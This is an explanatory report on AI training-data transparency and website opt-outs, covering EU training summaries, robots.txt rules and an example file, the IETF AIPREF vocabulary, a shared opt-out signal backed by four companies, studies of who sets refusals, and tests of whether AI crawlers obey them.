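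Bria 3.2, an image model trained only on licensed data, also received an A for usefulness. Developers have to disclose so little about licensed data that they can complete that part of the form without naming any picture libraries. If Ines's friend had sold the party photo to a picture library, Ines couldn't tell from a perfect score whether a model was trained on it.

OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra names Common Crawl, but that doesn't tell Ines whether her post was included. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running assessment by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, gives the summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. It gives Microsoft's document for Phi-4 a D and an F. Microsoft answered a question in that document about whether it had used public data by writing that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

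Developers' public summaries of their training data often have gaps. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the websites it crawls, although the summary form asks for them. Most mentioned Common Crawl without saying which version they used. Each version is a separate crawl, so someone who wanted to know whether a particular forum was included couldn't tell which one to check.

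Even a fully completed form wouldn't tell Ines whether her data was used. Shen and colleagues matched the aims of disclosure laws to the information each aim requires. To find out whether a model trained on her name or likeness, a person needs a membership query, in which she submits a text or picture and the developer answers whether it was in the corpus. They found no current policy that requires developers to offer such queries, which would be costly and might reveal how a company prepares its data. A match is also hard to define when the corpus contains an altered copy or a translation, and a search for Ines's name alone would bring up everyone else who shares it.

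### Whether anyone notices

Most of the evidence on whether people understand such notices comes from other fields. Shen and colleagues cite US home loans, where borrowers face 50 different disclosure forms and struggle to see the risks the forms describe. Shen and colleagues expect complete accounts of AI training data to overwhelm ordinary readers in the same way. Simplifying the text may not help much, since it did little for privacy notices in the experiment Solove cites.

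For AI summaries, the clearest evidence is that even specialists had trouble finding them. Blankvoort and colleagues used search engines and AI chatbots, then went through model repositories, legal pages and technical reports by hand. By August, Google, Anthropic and Mistral had each put summaries on a dedicated page, but the AI Accountability Lab found these only by chance. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. Ines has probably never heard of the document, whereas these researchers knew its name and had a reason to look for it.

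If she did find a notice, it would probably be too general to help her. In a notice written partly for people without an account, Anthropic says it may "incidentally" process their personal data. That is accurate, but it applies to almost anyone who has appeared on a public web page. Developers also have little reason to be more specific. Shen and colleagues compare this with US food labels. After sesame became an allergen that producers had to declare, more of them listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting was less likely to bring a penalty. Any developer can just as safely state that a corpus may contain personal data.

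Notice can also come too late. The EU summary is due when a model goes on the market. By then the developer has trained the model and can't easily remove her post. A GDPR notice could appear earlier, but if it is only a page on the developer's website, she would have to visit the page between collection and training.

The forum is better placed to tell her, since it presumably has her email address, though it can't warn her about the party photo. A warning could also weaken her position. In another of the EDPB's examples, a freely accessible platform doesn't prohibit scraping and tells its users that it may happen. The EDPB concludes that those users can reasonably expect developers to train on what they post, which makes it easier for a developer to justify doing so without consent.

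### Readers other than Ines

One reply is that these documents can help Ines even if she never reads them. Few people read company accounts, but analysts and tax authorities do. Shen and colleagues want disclosure laws to be written for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain complicated information so that others can act on it.

There is already some evidence that this works. Maynard, in *EU AI Act Training Transparency*, collected the summaries for 11 models in one dataset in July 2026 and considered the missing developers the most informative part. The AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries by early December, up from 39 in August, and it publishes a list of 46 models that appear to need a summary but don't have one. The threat of fines probably explains much of the increase, but the list gives the AI Office, which is investigating compliance, an obvious place to start.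 Apertus's developers also met the researchers, confirmed the problems the researchers had found, and said they would take these into account in the next summary.

Outside readers can spot gaps in a disclosure more easily than they can verify its contents. They can't tell by querying a model whether its developer obtained consent or left a source off the list. Shen and colleagues note that in 1994 US regulators tested a random sample of foods and found that 48% had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. The regulators later stopped random testing, and testing food in a laboratory is much simpler than auditing a training corpus.

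Journalists and researchers also need details that most summaries leave out. If a developer named the Common Crawl versions it used, a reporter could check whether those versions included the health forum and write a story that its members might read. The story would reach far more of them than a page on the developer's website. It would be less likely to reach the people in the photo-sharing site's pictures, because many of them have never had an account there.

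## How a website can refuse AI training

A website can keep AI crawlers out with a login, a paywall or software that blocks them. It can also publish an opt-out signal and rely on developers to comply. The usual signal is robots.txt, a text file that the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed in 1994, when badly written crawlers were overloading websites. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version, RFC 9309, in September 2022.

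### How robots.txt works

The file sits at a fixed address, such as example.com/robots.txt. A well-behaved crawler fetches it before anything else on the site and normally checks for a new version at least once a day. The file consists of groups. Each group starts with one or more User-agent lines, which name crawlers, followed by Allow and Disallow lines, which list paths (a path is the part of a web address after the site's name). The crawler then follows these steps:

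1. It looks for groups that name it. If it finds several, it combines their rules.
2. If no group names it, it uses the group for "*", which covers every crawler without a group of its own. If there is no such group, it may fetch everything.
3. For each page it wants, it finds the longest path in its group that matches the page's address, and obeys that rule. Allow wins a tie, and the crawler may fetch any page that matches no rule.

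For example, if a group contains "Disallow: /" and "Allow: /press/", the crawler may fetch /press/portrait.jpg, because "/press/" is a longer match than "/". It may not fetch anything outside that folder.

These rules cover only fetching. RFC 9309 has no way to state what a crawler's operator may do with a page afterwards, and a crawler that ignores robots.txt can still fetch the page.

### A file for a small photography site

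Suppose the friend who photographed Ines at the party also runs a small photography site. The friend wants clients to find the site through search engines and wants AI developers to leave the portfolio alone, but doesn't mind what they do with the press kit. The friend might write this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /clients/

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: Meta-ExternalAgent
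User-agent: CCBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

| Line | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `*` | Lets search crawlers fetch everything except the client galleries | Any AI crawler the friend hasn't listed gets the same access |
| `GPTBot`, `ClaudeBot`, `Meta-ExternalAgent` | Ask the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to fetch only the press kit | The companies may get copies of the photos from someone else |
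| `CCBot` | Asks Common Crawl to fetch only the press kit | Earlier snapshots may already contain the portfolio |
| `Google-Extended` | Asks Google not to train future Gemini models on anything but the press kit | Google still fetches the whole portfolio for its search engine |
| `__usage_ai-training` | Refuses training by every company that reads this new shared signal | Companies are only starting to support it |

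It is easy to make mistakes in such a file. A crawler with its own group ignores the "*" group, so if the friend had disallowed only /portfolio/ for GPTBot, it could have fetched the client galleries. The file is also public, so anyone can open it and see where those galleries are. If they are private, they need a password.

A robots.txt file also covers only the host it sits on. If the friend's pages load pictures from an image-hosting company's address, that company's robots.txt applies to the pictures, and the friend's file covers only the pages.

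Google-Extended differs from the other names because no crawler uses it. Google fetches pages with its ordinary crawlers, then checks the Google-Extended rules to decide how it may use them. Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that the name covers both training and grounding (giving a model web pages to draw on while it answers a question). A site can't use it to refuse one and allow the other.

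### Newer signals about use

Several organisations have designed signals for stating directly how content may be used. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, a standards body, developed the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep). "TDM" stands for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. The start-up Spawning launched ai.txt in 2023. That same year, the IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, added a data-mining field to its standard for photo metadata (information stored inside an image file). Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, introduced Content Signals in 2025.

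| Signal | Who places it | What it can express | Who recognises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDMRep | The site owner, in a file on the server, in page code or in the headers sent with a page | Mining reserved or not, with a link to licence terms | Mostly European publishers; few large AI developers have committed to it |
| Content Signals | The site owner, or Cloudflare on the owner's behalf, in robots.txt | Separate answers for search, AI training and use in AI answers | Sites that use Cloudflare; crawlers that don't know the line skip it |
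| ai.txt | The site owner, in a file on the server | Permission or refusal by type of file, such as images or text | Developers who use Spawning's tools |
| Photo metadata | The photographer, or anyone who edits the file | No mining, no AI training, or no mining except for search | Some photo software; few AI developers have committed to checking it |

Content Signals come closest to what the friend wants, since a site can use a single line to allow search and refuse training. TDMRep suits a newspaper willing to sell access, because it can direct developers to a licence. Spawning designed ai.txt for datasets such as CommonPool, which are lists of image addresses. A developer's software is meant to check ai.txt when it downloads each picture, so a site can refuse even after someone has compiled the list.

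Only metadata stays with the picture when someone copies it to another site, and even metadata is often removed. Nottingham and Krishnan's *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (2026) points out that websites routinely strip it to make files smaller and to protect privacy, since it can reveal details such as where a photo was taken. Plain text has nowhere to put metadata, so Ines's forum post couldn't carry a refusal.

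None of these signals is on its way to becoming an official internet standard, and a developer that wanted to respect them all would have to check at least four places.

### The IETF's search for common terms

Nottingham and Krishnan describe a workshop that the Internet Architecture Board, a committee of the IETF, held in September 2024 with AI companies, publishers and campaigners. Participants disagreed about whether refusals were a problem for AI. Some worried about losing data, while one AI company said that "there are plenty of tokens available". One participant remarked that "robots.txt is broken and we broke it", and the group agreed that the existing arrangements helped nobody, because publishers had to find out how each company's opt-out worked and keep watching for new companies.

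The participants also discussed why a signal can't be very detailed. A photographer might allow AI training on condition that nobody uses the model for military purposes. But a general-purpose model draws on everything it has learned at once, so it can't set aside that photographer's work when a soldier uses it. The developer would have to leave those photos out of training, or train a separate model for each combination of conditions. Most thought a complex set of terms was unlikely to succeed.

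The IETF set up its AI Preferences (AIPREF) working group in early 2025. The group has been writing two documents. One defines the uses a site can allow or refuse. The other, *AI Preference Attachment* (2025), specifies how to express those choices, including through a new Content-Usage line in robots.txt.

IETF groups work by rough consensus. Before a document can move on, the group holds a last call for any remaining objections. The definitions went to last call in September 2025 and failed. In slides for a later meeting, the group's leaders wrote that they had not realised how strongly members disagreed, and they moved the target date from August 2025 to August 2026.

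The rejected version had a broad category for all automated processing and narrower ones for AI training. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026) describes an attempt to define categories by what a system produces instead of what goes into it. That approach also failed. By December, Keller and Thomson's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2025) had only two categories, one for making large general-purpose models and one for search. According to IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), the group later agreed to drop its definitions of "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" because it didn't need them.

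IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), an AI-generated account of a March meeting, records a concern that search engines could require sites to accept AI training as a condition of being listed. A separate search category would let a site allow search and refuse AI training, but search has been particularly difficult to define because search engines now use AI so widely.

The September 2026 version by Keller and Thomson (2026) has three categories:

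- **AI Training** is using a file "to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model".
- **AI Use** is giving a file to a generative model as input when the user didn't supply it directly. This includes grounding.
- **Search** is using a file in a service that mainly directs people to the original. The service must link to the source and may show excerpts, but not AI summaries.

A site can allow each use, refuse it, or state no preference. If two signals conflict, the refusal normally applies. The draft does not specify what developers should do when a site has stated no preference, as is true of most existing pages.

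Under these definitions, a site that allows Search also allows developers to train AI models on its content, as long as they use those models only for search. A model that only classifies, ranks or scores doesn't count as generative, so refusing AI Training would apparently not stop a company from training a facial recognition system on portraits on the site. That could be worse for the people in the portraits than training a chatbot.

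The draft's definitions do not yet have consensus, according to a note in it. Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage* (2026) reports that the document on attaching preferences had lapsed by August 2026. Even a finished standard wouldn't oblige anyone to comply. In *IETF AI-Pref Wiki*, Laurent Le Meur (2026) reminded the TDMRep mailing list that the whole project is about "preferences" and not strict constraints.

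### One signal for four companies

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour a single robots.txt signal for refusing AI training. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, had written the specification, and he submitted it to the IETF the same day. He told the AIPREF mailing list that Anthropic had started working on support for it.

Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* puts the name of a use on the User-agent line, where a crawler's name would normally go. The last group in the friend's file does this to refuse training on the whole site except the press kit, where it states a preference in favour of training. The usual path and longest-match rules apply, and Kelley takes the definition of AI training from the AIPREF draft.

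The signal's main advantage is that it needs no new kind of line. Sasson notes that Google's software drops any robots.txt line it doesn't recognise, which would be a problem for a new one such as Content-Usage. Existing software can read a group with an unfamiliar name, and crawlers that don't know the name skip it. Kessler (2026) explains in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* that the name starts with a double underscore because some software matches names loosely and might otherwise mistake the group for one about a crawler.

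The "*" group doesn't count towards the new signal. A site that has told every crawler to stay away from every page has therefore expressed no preference about training, and needs to add the new group to do so. The new group doesn't cover fetching, so a training crawler can respect it and still download the page. The friend should keep the GPTBot and ClaudeBot lines for that reason, and because not all the companies have started to honour the new signal.

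*Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) compares the companies' announcements and finds no common start date or approach to grounding.

| Company | When it will honour the signal | How it will treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 | As a refusal of training only, with a separate setting for grounding |
| Google | Early 2027 | As a refusal of both training and grounding under Google-Extended, unless the site has a rule for that name |
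| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Alongside its existing crawler rules |
| Anthropic | No date given | No details given |

If a site refuses training with the shared signal, it will also stop appearing in answers from Google's Gemini app that draw on web pages. The site can prevent this by explicitly allowing Google-Extended, but that also allows training. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's John Mueller, who presents the company's separate control as a way for sites to "tailor" their choices. Neither choice affects a site's place in ordinary Google search results. AI summaries on the search page have their own opt-out in Search Console, Google's tool for site owners.

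Microsoft lets sites choose separately, but its switch to new controls could undo some sites' existing refusals. Since 2023, sites have been able to refuse Microsoft's AI uses by adding a NoArchive or NoCache tag to a page. Microsoft will stop treating these tags as AI controls on 1 March 2027. Before then, according to Sasson, it will start ignoring them on any site where it finds one of the new preferences. If the friend has NoArchive tags on some pages, adding the new group to robots.txt will make Microsoft ignore those tags, and the pages will become available for grounding by default. To prevent this, the friend would have to add Microsoft's new grounding preference to each page.

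In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises that its existing controls will stay in force, but it doesn't explain what happens if a site allows GPTBot and refuses training through the shared signal. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that Meta has made no commitment to the signal, though its spokesperson Andy Stone posted that the company favours letting publishers say how others may use their content.

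### What critics make of it

Alissa Cooper directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, and took part in the 2024 workshop. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026), she makes two main criticisms of the signal. The first is that it has no official status. Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, which receives more than 1,000 each year. The AIPREF group had not discussed this one and had already adopted another draft with a similar mechanism. But if the four largest search and AI companies support Kelley's version and websites start using it, it may become the standard in practice whatever the group decides.

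Abu-Fadel reports that Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, calls the companies' approach "the antithesis" of the standards process. The companies can reply that the process had already taken almost two years, and that the definition of AI training was one of the few things it had made progress on.

Cooper's second criticism is that the signal covers only training. Publishers now worry at least as much about AI products that fetch their articles and answer readers' questions, so readers don't need to visit the site. The AIPREF draft already defined search, and Google and Microsoft, which run almost all of the web search market, could have offered sites a simple way to accept search and refuse training. The friend can get roughly that result at both companies, but only by learning how each one's settings work, which the shared signal was meant to make unnecessary.

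Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that sells advertising for websites, calls the signal "window dressing". He points out that the four companies have not promised to stop buying data from other scrapers or using Common Crawl. This is probably the most serious gap for the friend, because a company that applies the signal only to pages its own crawler fetches could skip the portfolio on the friend's site and still train on the copy in Common Crawl.

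Springer also objects that the proposal allows training unless a site refuses. He is right about the effect unless the law requires permission, because developers already train on pages that state no preference. Strictly, though, a site without the new group has expressed no preference either way.

### When a refusal has legal force

In the EU, a machine-readable refusal can have legal consequences. The 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to works copy them for text and data mining. Article 4(3) removes that permission if the rightsholder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for works online. A developer that copies the work anyway needs a licence or another exception. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting such refusals. Most large American and European developers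 have signed a voluntary EU code of practice that commits them to follow robots.txt.

The directive doesn't define "machine-readable". The term's meaning was an issue in *Kneschke v. LAION*, a German case about the dataset that preceded CommonPool. In 2021, LAION downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock photo agency's website to check that the picture matched its caption. The agency's terms of use, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated programs from downloading or scraping its content. Kneschke argued that these terms were a valid refusal.

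A Hamburg court rejected Kneschke's claim in 2024 because the directive has a separate exception for scientific research, which rightsholders can't opt out of. But the court suggested that ordinary language might count as machine-readable, since AI can understand it. In December 2025 the city's appeal court also ruled for LAION but was less receptive to that idea. It held that software must be able to detect a refusal and act on it automatically, and that Kneschke had not shown that the technology of 2021 could do this with the agency's terms. LAION could therefore rely on the general mining exception as well as the one for research. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

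The ruling concerned copying a picture to build a dataset, not training a model on it. Under the ruling, copying done today could be judged differently, because current models can easily read a page of legal terms. A photographer who doesn't want to test that in court should use robots.txt or another signal designed for software. Even then, a research organisation that qualifies for the research exception can still copy the picture.

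Article 4(3) gives rightsholders the right to refuse. On the photography site, the friend owns both the site and the pictures, so the friend can use robots.txt to refuse. On the photo-sharing site, the friend owns the copyright in the party photo, but the company controls robots.txt. Ines owns neither the site nor the photo, and the article gives her no right to refuse.

### Beyond a site's reach

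A refusal in robots.txt doesn't cover copies of the content on other sites. If a blogger copies a picture from the friend's portfolio, the blog's robots.txt applies to the copy. A new refusal also doesn't remove what crawlers have already collected. Common Crawl was collecting pages long before most people had a reason to refuse AI training, and developers can't easily update a finished model when a site's owner later refuses. Nottingham and Krishnan report that some workshop participants worried that material published before its authors had heard of language models remains available because it carries no refusal.

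Site signals also give the people named or pictured on a site no way to state their own preferences. Keller and Thomson note that a developer reading a preference in robots.txt can tell only that it came from the server, not whether it reflects the wishes of the site owner, the photographer or anyone else. Photo metadata can include the names of the people pictured and whether they have signed a release, but its data-mining field records the terms on which others may use the picture, which Ines doesn't set.

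A woman who posted on a health forum may benefit when the forum refuses AI training. A crawler that obeys the refusal doesn't collect her post, whatever the forum's reasons. The refusal also counts in her favour under data protection law, since the European Data Protection Board considers whether a site tried to keep crawlers out when it assesses what people could reasonably expect. But the forum can withdraw its refusal without asking her, for example if an AI company offers to pay for the archive.

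The photo-sharing company could add a Disallow line to its robots.txt file for the party photo alone if Ines asked. It couldn't do this for everyone, because the site may hold millions of pictures and RFC 9309 only requires crawlers to read the first 500 kibibytes of the file, which is enough for about 10,000 lines of 50 characters.

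## Who sets website refusals and whether crawlers obey

Often a hosting company, not the site's owner, wrote the refusal in a site's robots.txt, and some crawlers never read the file. Researchers have studied who writes refusals by comparing the files of millions of sites, and whether crawlers obey by setting up their own websites and recording which crawlers visit.

### The rise in refusals

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited about 14,000 web domains used in the open training corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They included the domains that supplied the most text and 10,000 chosen at random, and used archived copies to track each site's robots.txt and terms of service from 2016 to April 2024.

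Few sites refused AI crawlers until 2023, when OpenAI and Google announced the names GPTBot and Google-Extended. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora came from sites that completely barred at least one AI or archive crawler. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7%. For the largest domains, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year.

Terms of service limited crawling for 45% of C4's tokens, while robots.txt did so for about 5%. Terms can set conditions that robots.txt can't, such as a ban on commercial use only, but Longpre and colleagues note that most crawlers don't follow them. Some sites prohibited crawling in their terms but had no robots.txt file.

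The robots.txt files also blocked some AI companies and not others in ways that few owners can have intended. Among C4's largest domains, sites with 25.9% of the tokens barred OpenAI's crawlers, but sites with 4.1% barred Meta's. Longpre and colleagues think many owners didn't know all the crawlers' names or couldn't keep their files up to date. The owners of 4.5% of sites presumably wanted to keep Anthropic out, but they barred "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", names that Anthropic says it doesn't own, and left its actual crawler, ClaudeBot, unblocked.

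### Who writes the line

Most website owners don't write their own robots.txt. The company that hosts the site or supplies its software usually generates the file, and may include a refusal. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, uses the term "delegated consent" for cases where a platform or other intermediary sets a consent signal for its users.

In October 2026, Lawenda visited every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain that Common Crawl had recorded. Of the 3,445,751 sites that answered, 45,837 refused AI training. The refusal rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Lawenda did not count sites whose only refusal was a blanket ban on crawlers, since such a rule doesn't mention AI.

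These rates are much lower than those for the largest domains in *Consent in Crisis*, mainly because most websites are small. Sites on a popularity ranking refused 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked sites in the same country. Among the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, 31% refused.

Lawenda then worked out who had set each refusal. A refusal counted as a vendor default if the file matched the template of a platform that refuses crawlers unless the owner changes the setting, and as a vendor option if the owner had to switch it on. Identical files on several sites suggested a plugin or a copied list. Lawenda classed the remaining files as written for one site, though 43% of them also looked machine-generated.

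Vendor defaults accounted for 78% of refusals on the Czech list, 71% on the Slovak list and 15% to 20% on the other three. Whether a platform's sites refuse depends heavily on how it sets the switch:

| Company | Setting | Share of its sites that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, a Polish platform for online shops | Refuses unless the owner changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, a platform for online shops | Refuses unless the owner changes it | 60.3% to 67.0% in its three main countries |
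| Cloudflare's ready-made robots.txt | Owner must switch it on | 0.32% to 2.09%, depending on the country |
| Squarespace, a website builder | Owner must switch it on | 0.19% |

The companies have different customers, which may explain part of the gap. But the lowest rate for a default is almost thirty times the highest rate for an option, and differences between customers seem unlikely to explain a gap that large.

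The five countries have all implemented the same EU directive. In Lawenda's statistical models, the platforms that sites in each country use account for about 90% of the difference between the Czech and German rates, so the higher Czech rate may not mean that Czechs object to AI training more than Germans do.

### One thousand Czech websites

Of 1,000 Czech sites on Lawenda's list, about 38 refuse AI training. About 30 of those follow a vendor default, almost always Shoptet's, which allows search, refuses training and states no preference about AI answers. The other eight or so use a file written for one site, a copied file or a setting the owner switched on.

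Lawenda checked archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops' files. In 23 of them, the refusal had appeared between mid-August and mid-September 2026. If those shops are typical, refusals per 1,000 Czech sites rose from about 8 to 38 in roughly a month because one company released a new setting.

Anyone can check a particular shop in a similar way, by comparing its robots.txt with those of other shops on the platform, reading the platform's help pages and finding out when the refusal line appeared. Lawenda also opened a trial shop and found the refusal already selected. A line that matches the default is poor evidence of what the owner wants, because the owner may agree with it or may never have seen it.

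A line that differs from the default is better evidence of a choice. About 1% of Shoptet shops explicitly permit every use, and someone probably chose that. Nearly 40% of the Czech shops have no line, which means the setting has no value, according to Shoptet's documentation. Lawenda doesn't establish why. If the owners cleared the setting themselves, shopkeepers are more attentive to it than studies of defaults would predict.

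### Refusals missing from the list

Lawenda's lists come from Common Crawl, which obeys robots.txt. Sites that bar its crawler therefore seldom appear on lists drawn from its records, and anyone who uses such a list to count refusals will miss most of those sites.

The Slovak registry publishes all its domain names, so Lawenda could draw 10,000 at random and measure the error. Of the sites that responded, 4.30% refused AI training, compared with 2.94% on the Slovak list. The list understates the refusal rate by about a third, and almost all the difference comes from sites that bar Common Crawl.

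| 1,000 sites from | Refuse AI training | Of these, follow a vendor default |
|---|---|---|
| the German list | 7 | 1 |
| the Czech list | 38 | 30 |
| the Slovak list | 29 | 21 |
| a random sample of the Slovak registry | 43 | 13 |

Vendor defaults account for 30% of refusals in the random sample, instead of 71%, so platforms also look less dominant. The Czech list probably has the same bias. If so, more than 38 in 1,000 Czech sites refuse, and less than 78% of the refusals come from a default. The Czech registry doesn't publish the names needed to check this.

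Some websites block crawlers without listing them in robots.txt. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, visited the 10,000 most popular websites under different names and found that 14% turned away visitors who gave either of two names associated with Anthropic. Only 2% of those sites also listed the names in robots.txt. Surveys of robots.txt miss such refusals, even though site owners who use blocking software have often made a firmer decision than those who edit a text file.

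### Protection, or a decision made without them

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 203 artists. Over 97% wanted a way to keep AI crawlers off their sites, and 59% had never heard of robots.txt. The researchers recruited through artists' own networks, and most respondents already used software to protect their pictures from AI, so they were probably more hostile to AI than artists in general.

The researchers then examined 1,182 artists' websites. Squarespace offers its customers a single button to refuse AI crawlers, and 49 of the 293 artists using Squarespace (17%) had pressed it. That rate is far above the 0.19% Lawenda found among ordinary Squarespace sites but far below the share of artists who say they want to refuse.

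Several other companies gave artists no control over robots.txt. ArtStation's file refused no crawlers, while Carbonmade's refused GPTBot and Common Crawl on every customer's site. If the friend who photographed Ines moved the photography site from ArtStation to Carbonmade, the site would start refusing both crawlers even though the friend's wishes hadn't changed.

The argument for refusing AI crawlers by default is that a site owner who hasn't refused them hasn't necessarily decided to allow them. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a survey of 569 startup websites, found that 467 named no AI crawler in robots.txt. Some of those companies want AI systems to read their pages, and others have probably never thought about it. A platform that writes no refusal leaves its customers' pages open to training without asking them. If most customers would refuse once they understood the choice,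 a default refusal gives more of them what they want than a button that few people find.

That condition may hold for artists, but nobody has asked the owners of Shoptet's shops. A shopkeeper may want AI models trained on information about the shop's products. Refusing can also reduce a site's traffic. PPC Land reports research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. Shoptet's customers probably risk less, since Shoptet's default refuses only training. But Shoptet could also change that default to permit training for thousands of shops in a single release.

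The law doesn't settle whether a refusal set by default counts. A developer could argue that a setting nobody has looked at isn't the express reservation that EU copyright law requires. In the LAION case, the Hamburg appeal court was willing to attribute a picture agency's refusal to the photographer, but the two had a contract. Where most refusals come from defaults, a ruling that defaults don't count would remove much of the protection that sites appear to have.

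Lawenda says platforms can refuse AI crawlers by default and tell owners how to change the setting, ask owners when they sign up, or leave the setting off. Asking at sign-up seems best because it gets an answer from people who would never open the settings page. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. To get an answer from existing customers, a platform would have to contact them.

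None of the three options gives a say to the people whose words are on the site. If Ines reviews a back brace on a Czech shop's website, a default refusal that the shopkeeper has never noticed protects her better than the shopkeeper's careful decision to allow training.

Liu and colleagues counted 484 popular sites that removed their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to companies that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, including the owner of Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. In that case, the company made the choice about text that its users had written.

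### Refusals in CommonPool

Lee and colleagues looked for signs of refusal in CommonPool, the dataset of image addresses and captions. They found that 60% of the English-language pairs from its 50 largest domains came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping. They also estimated that about 122 million pairs in the full dataset carry a copyright notice or claim, and that 9% to 13% of the images have a watermark. A copyright notice is a claim of ownership and not necessarily a refusal to allow training, but a developer who finds one should at least look for the terms.

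The 60% figure is a rough guide to what owners wanted. Nearly half of the pairs from those domains came from content delivery or web-hosting companies, whose terms may differ from those of the site that displayed the picture. CommonPool doesn't record the address of that site, so nobody can check that site's terms.

Developers would also struggle to leave out watermarked images. LAION-5B, CommonPool's predecessor, includes a score for how likely each image is to have a watermark. Lee and colleagues checked 1,308 images by hand and found that the score missed about half of the watermarked ones, and that about two-thirds of the images it flagged had no watermark.

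Refusals in robots.txt were common but often didn't cover the people downloading the images. Among image-text pairs from sites whose files named GPTBot, 93% came from sites that barred it completely. Among pairs from sites whose files had rules for every crawler, only 3.9% came from sites that barred them all. A rule for GPTBot doesn't apply to a researcher who downloads the pictures in CommonPool.

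Many sites in the dataset also bar Common Crawl, the source of CommonPool's addresses. Lee and colleagues suspect that these sites added their restrictions after Common Crawl had visited. If so, Common Crawl did not violate them. But CommonPool still lists the sites' pictures, and everyone who downloads the dataset fetches those pictures despite the later restrictions.

### Which crawlers obeyed

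In tests, large developers' training crawlers mostly obeyed robots.txt, while tools that fetch pages during a chat often didn't. Liu and colleagues set up two websites in September 2024. One site's robots.txt file barred all crawlers, and the other's barred AI crawlers by name. The researchers linked to both sites from their own pages and waited six months.

Nine AI crawlers visited during the experiment, and seven obeyed robots.txt: one each from Amazon, Apple, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, and two from OpenAI. ByteDance's crawler, Bytespider, read the file and fetched pages anyway. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for people using ChatGPT, visited once without reading the file. Most of the 24 names on the researchers' list never appeared, so the experiment doesn't show whether they obey. It also can't test Google-Extended, because that isn't a crawler.

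The researchers also asked AI assistants to open the two sites. ChatGPT and Meta's assistant obeyed the sites' robots.txt files. Of 23 crawlers that other companies run for apps in ChatGPT's store, one obeyed the files and 20 never requested them.

ChatGPT appears to have changed since then. From September to November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI about pages on two test sites (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026). Only Anthropic's fetcher requested robots.txt, and it had done so within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. The test sites' robots.txt files allowed everything, so this part of the experiment can't show whether Anthropic's fetcher would have obeyed a refusal.

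OpenAI's documentation says that robots.txt rules "may not apply" when a user asks for a page. This is partly reasonable, because the user could open the same page in a browser without checking robots.txt. But a browser normally shows the page to one person, while Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI kept copies for between half an hour and more than a day and used them to answer other people's questions. Liu and colleagues say such a page could also end up in training data if the company trains on its users' chats.

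Crawlers may also be less likely to obey stricter rules. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* cites a controlled study in which compliance varied with the type of crawler and fell as the rules in robots.txt became stricter. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to block crawlers from a whole site, the strictest rule the file allows.

Industry figures suggest that crawlers disobey often enough to matter. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI developers, found that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that sites had disallowed, according to PPC Land. TollBit gains customers if publishers think robots.txt doesn't work, so its figure deserves less weight than the academic tests, though it comes from real sites.

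### What a server log can show

The friend could run a small version of these tests on the photography site. A web server can log each request's time, page and network address, along with the name the visitor gives. If GPTBot requests robots.txt and then fetches only the press kit, it has obeyed the friend's file.

Any program can call itself GPTBot, so a site owner can check a visitor using that name by comparing its network address with those OpenAI publishes. Liu and colleagues made such comparisons where they could, but some companies, including Anthropic at the time, published no addresses. For those companies' crawlers, the researchers relied on what other site owners had seen.

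If GPTBot never appears in the log, the friend learns very little, because the crawler may not have found the site, or OpenAI may have a copy of the portfolio from Common Crawl. The log also can't show what happens to a page after a permitted visit. Companies say that pages fetched for AI search don't go into training, but Liu and colleagues point out that site owners can't verify this.

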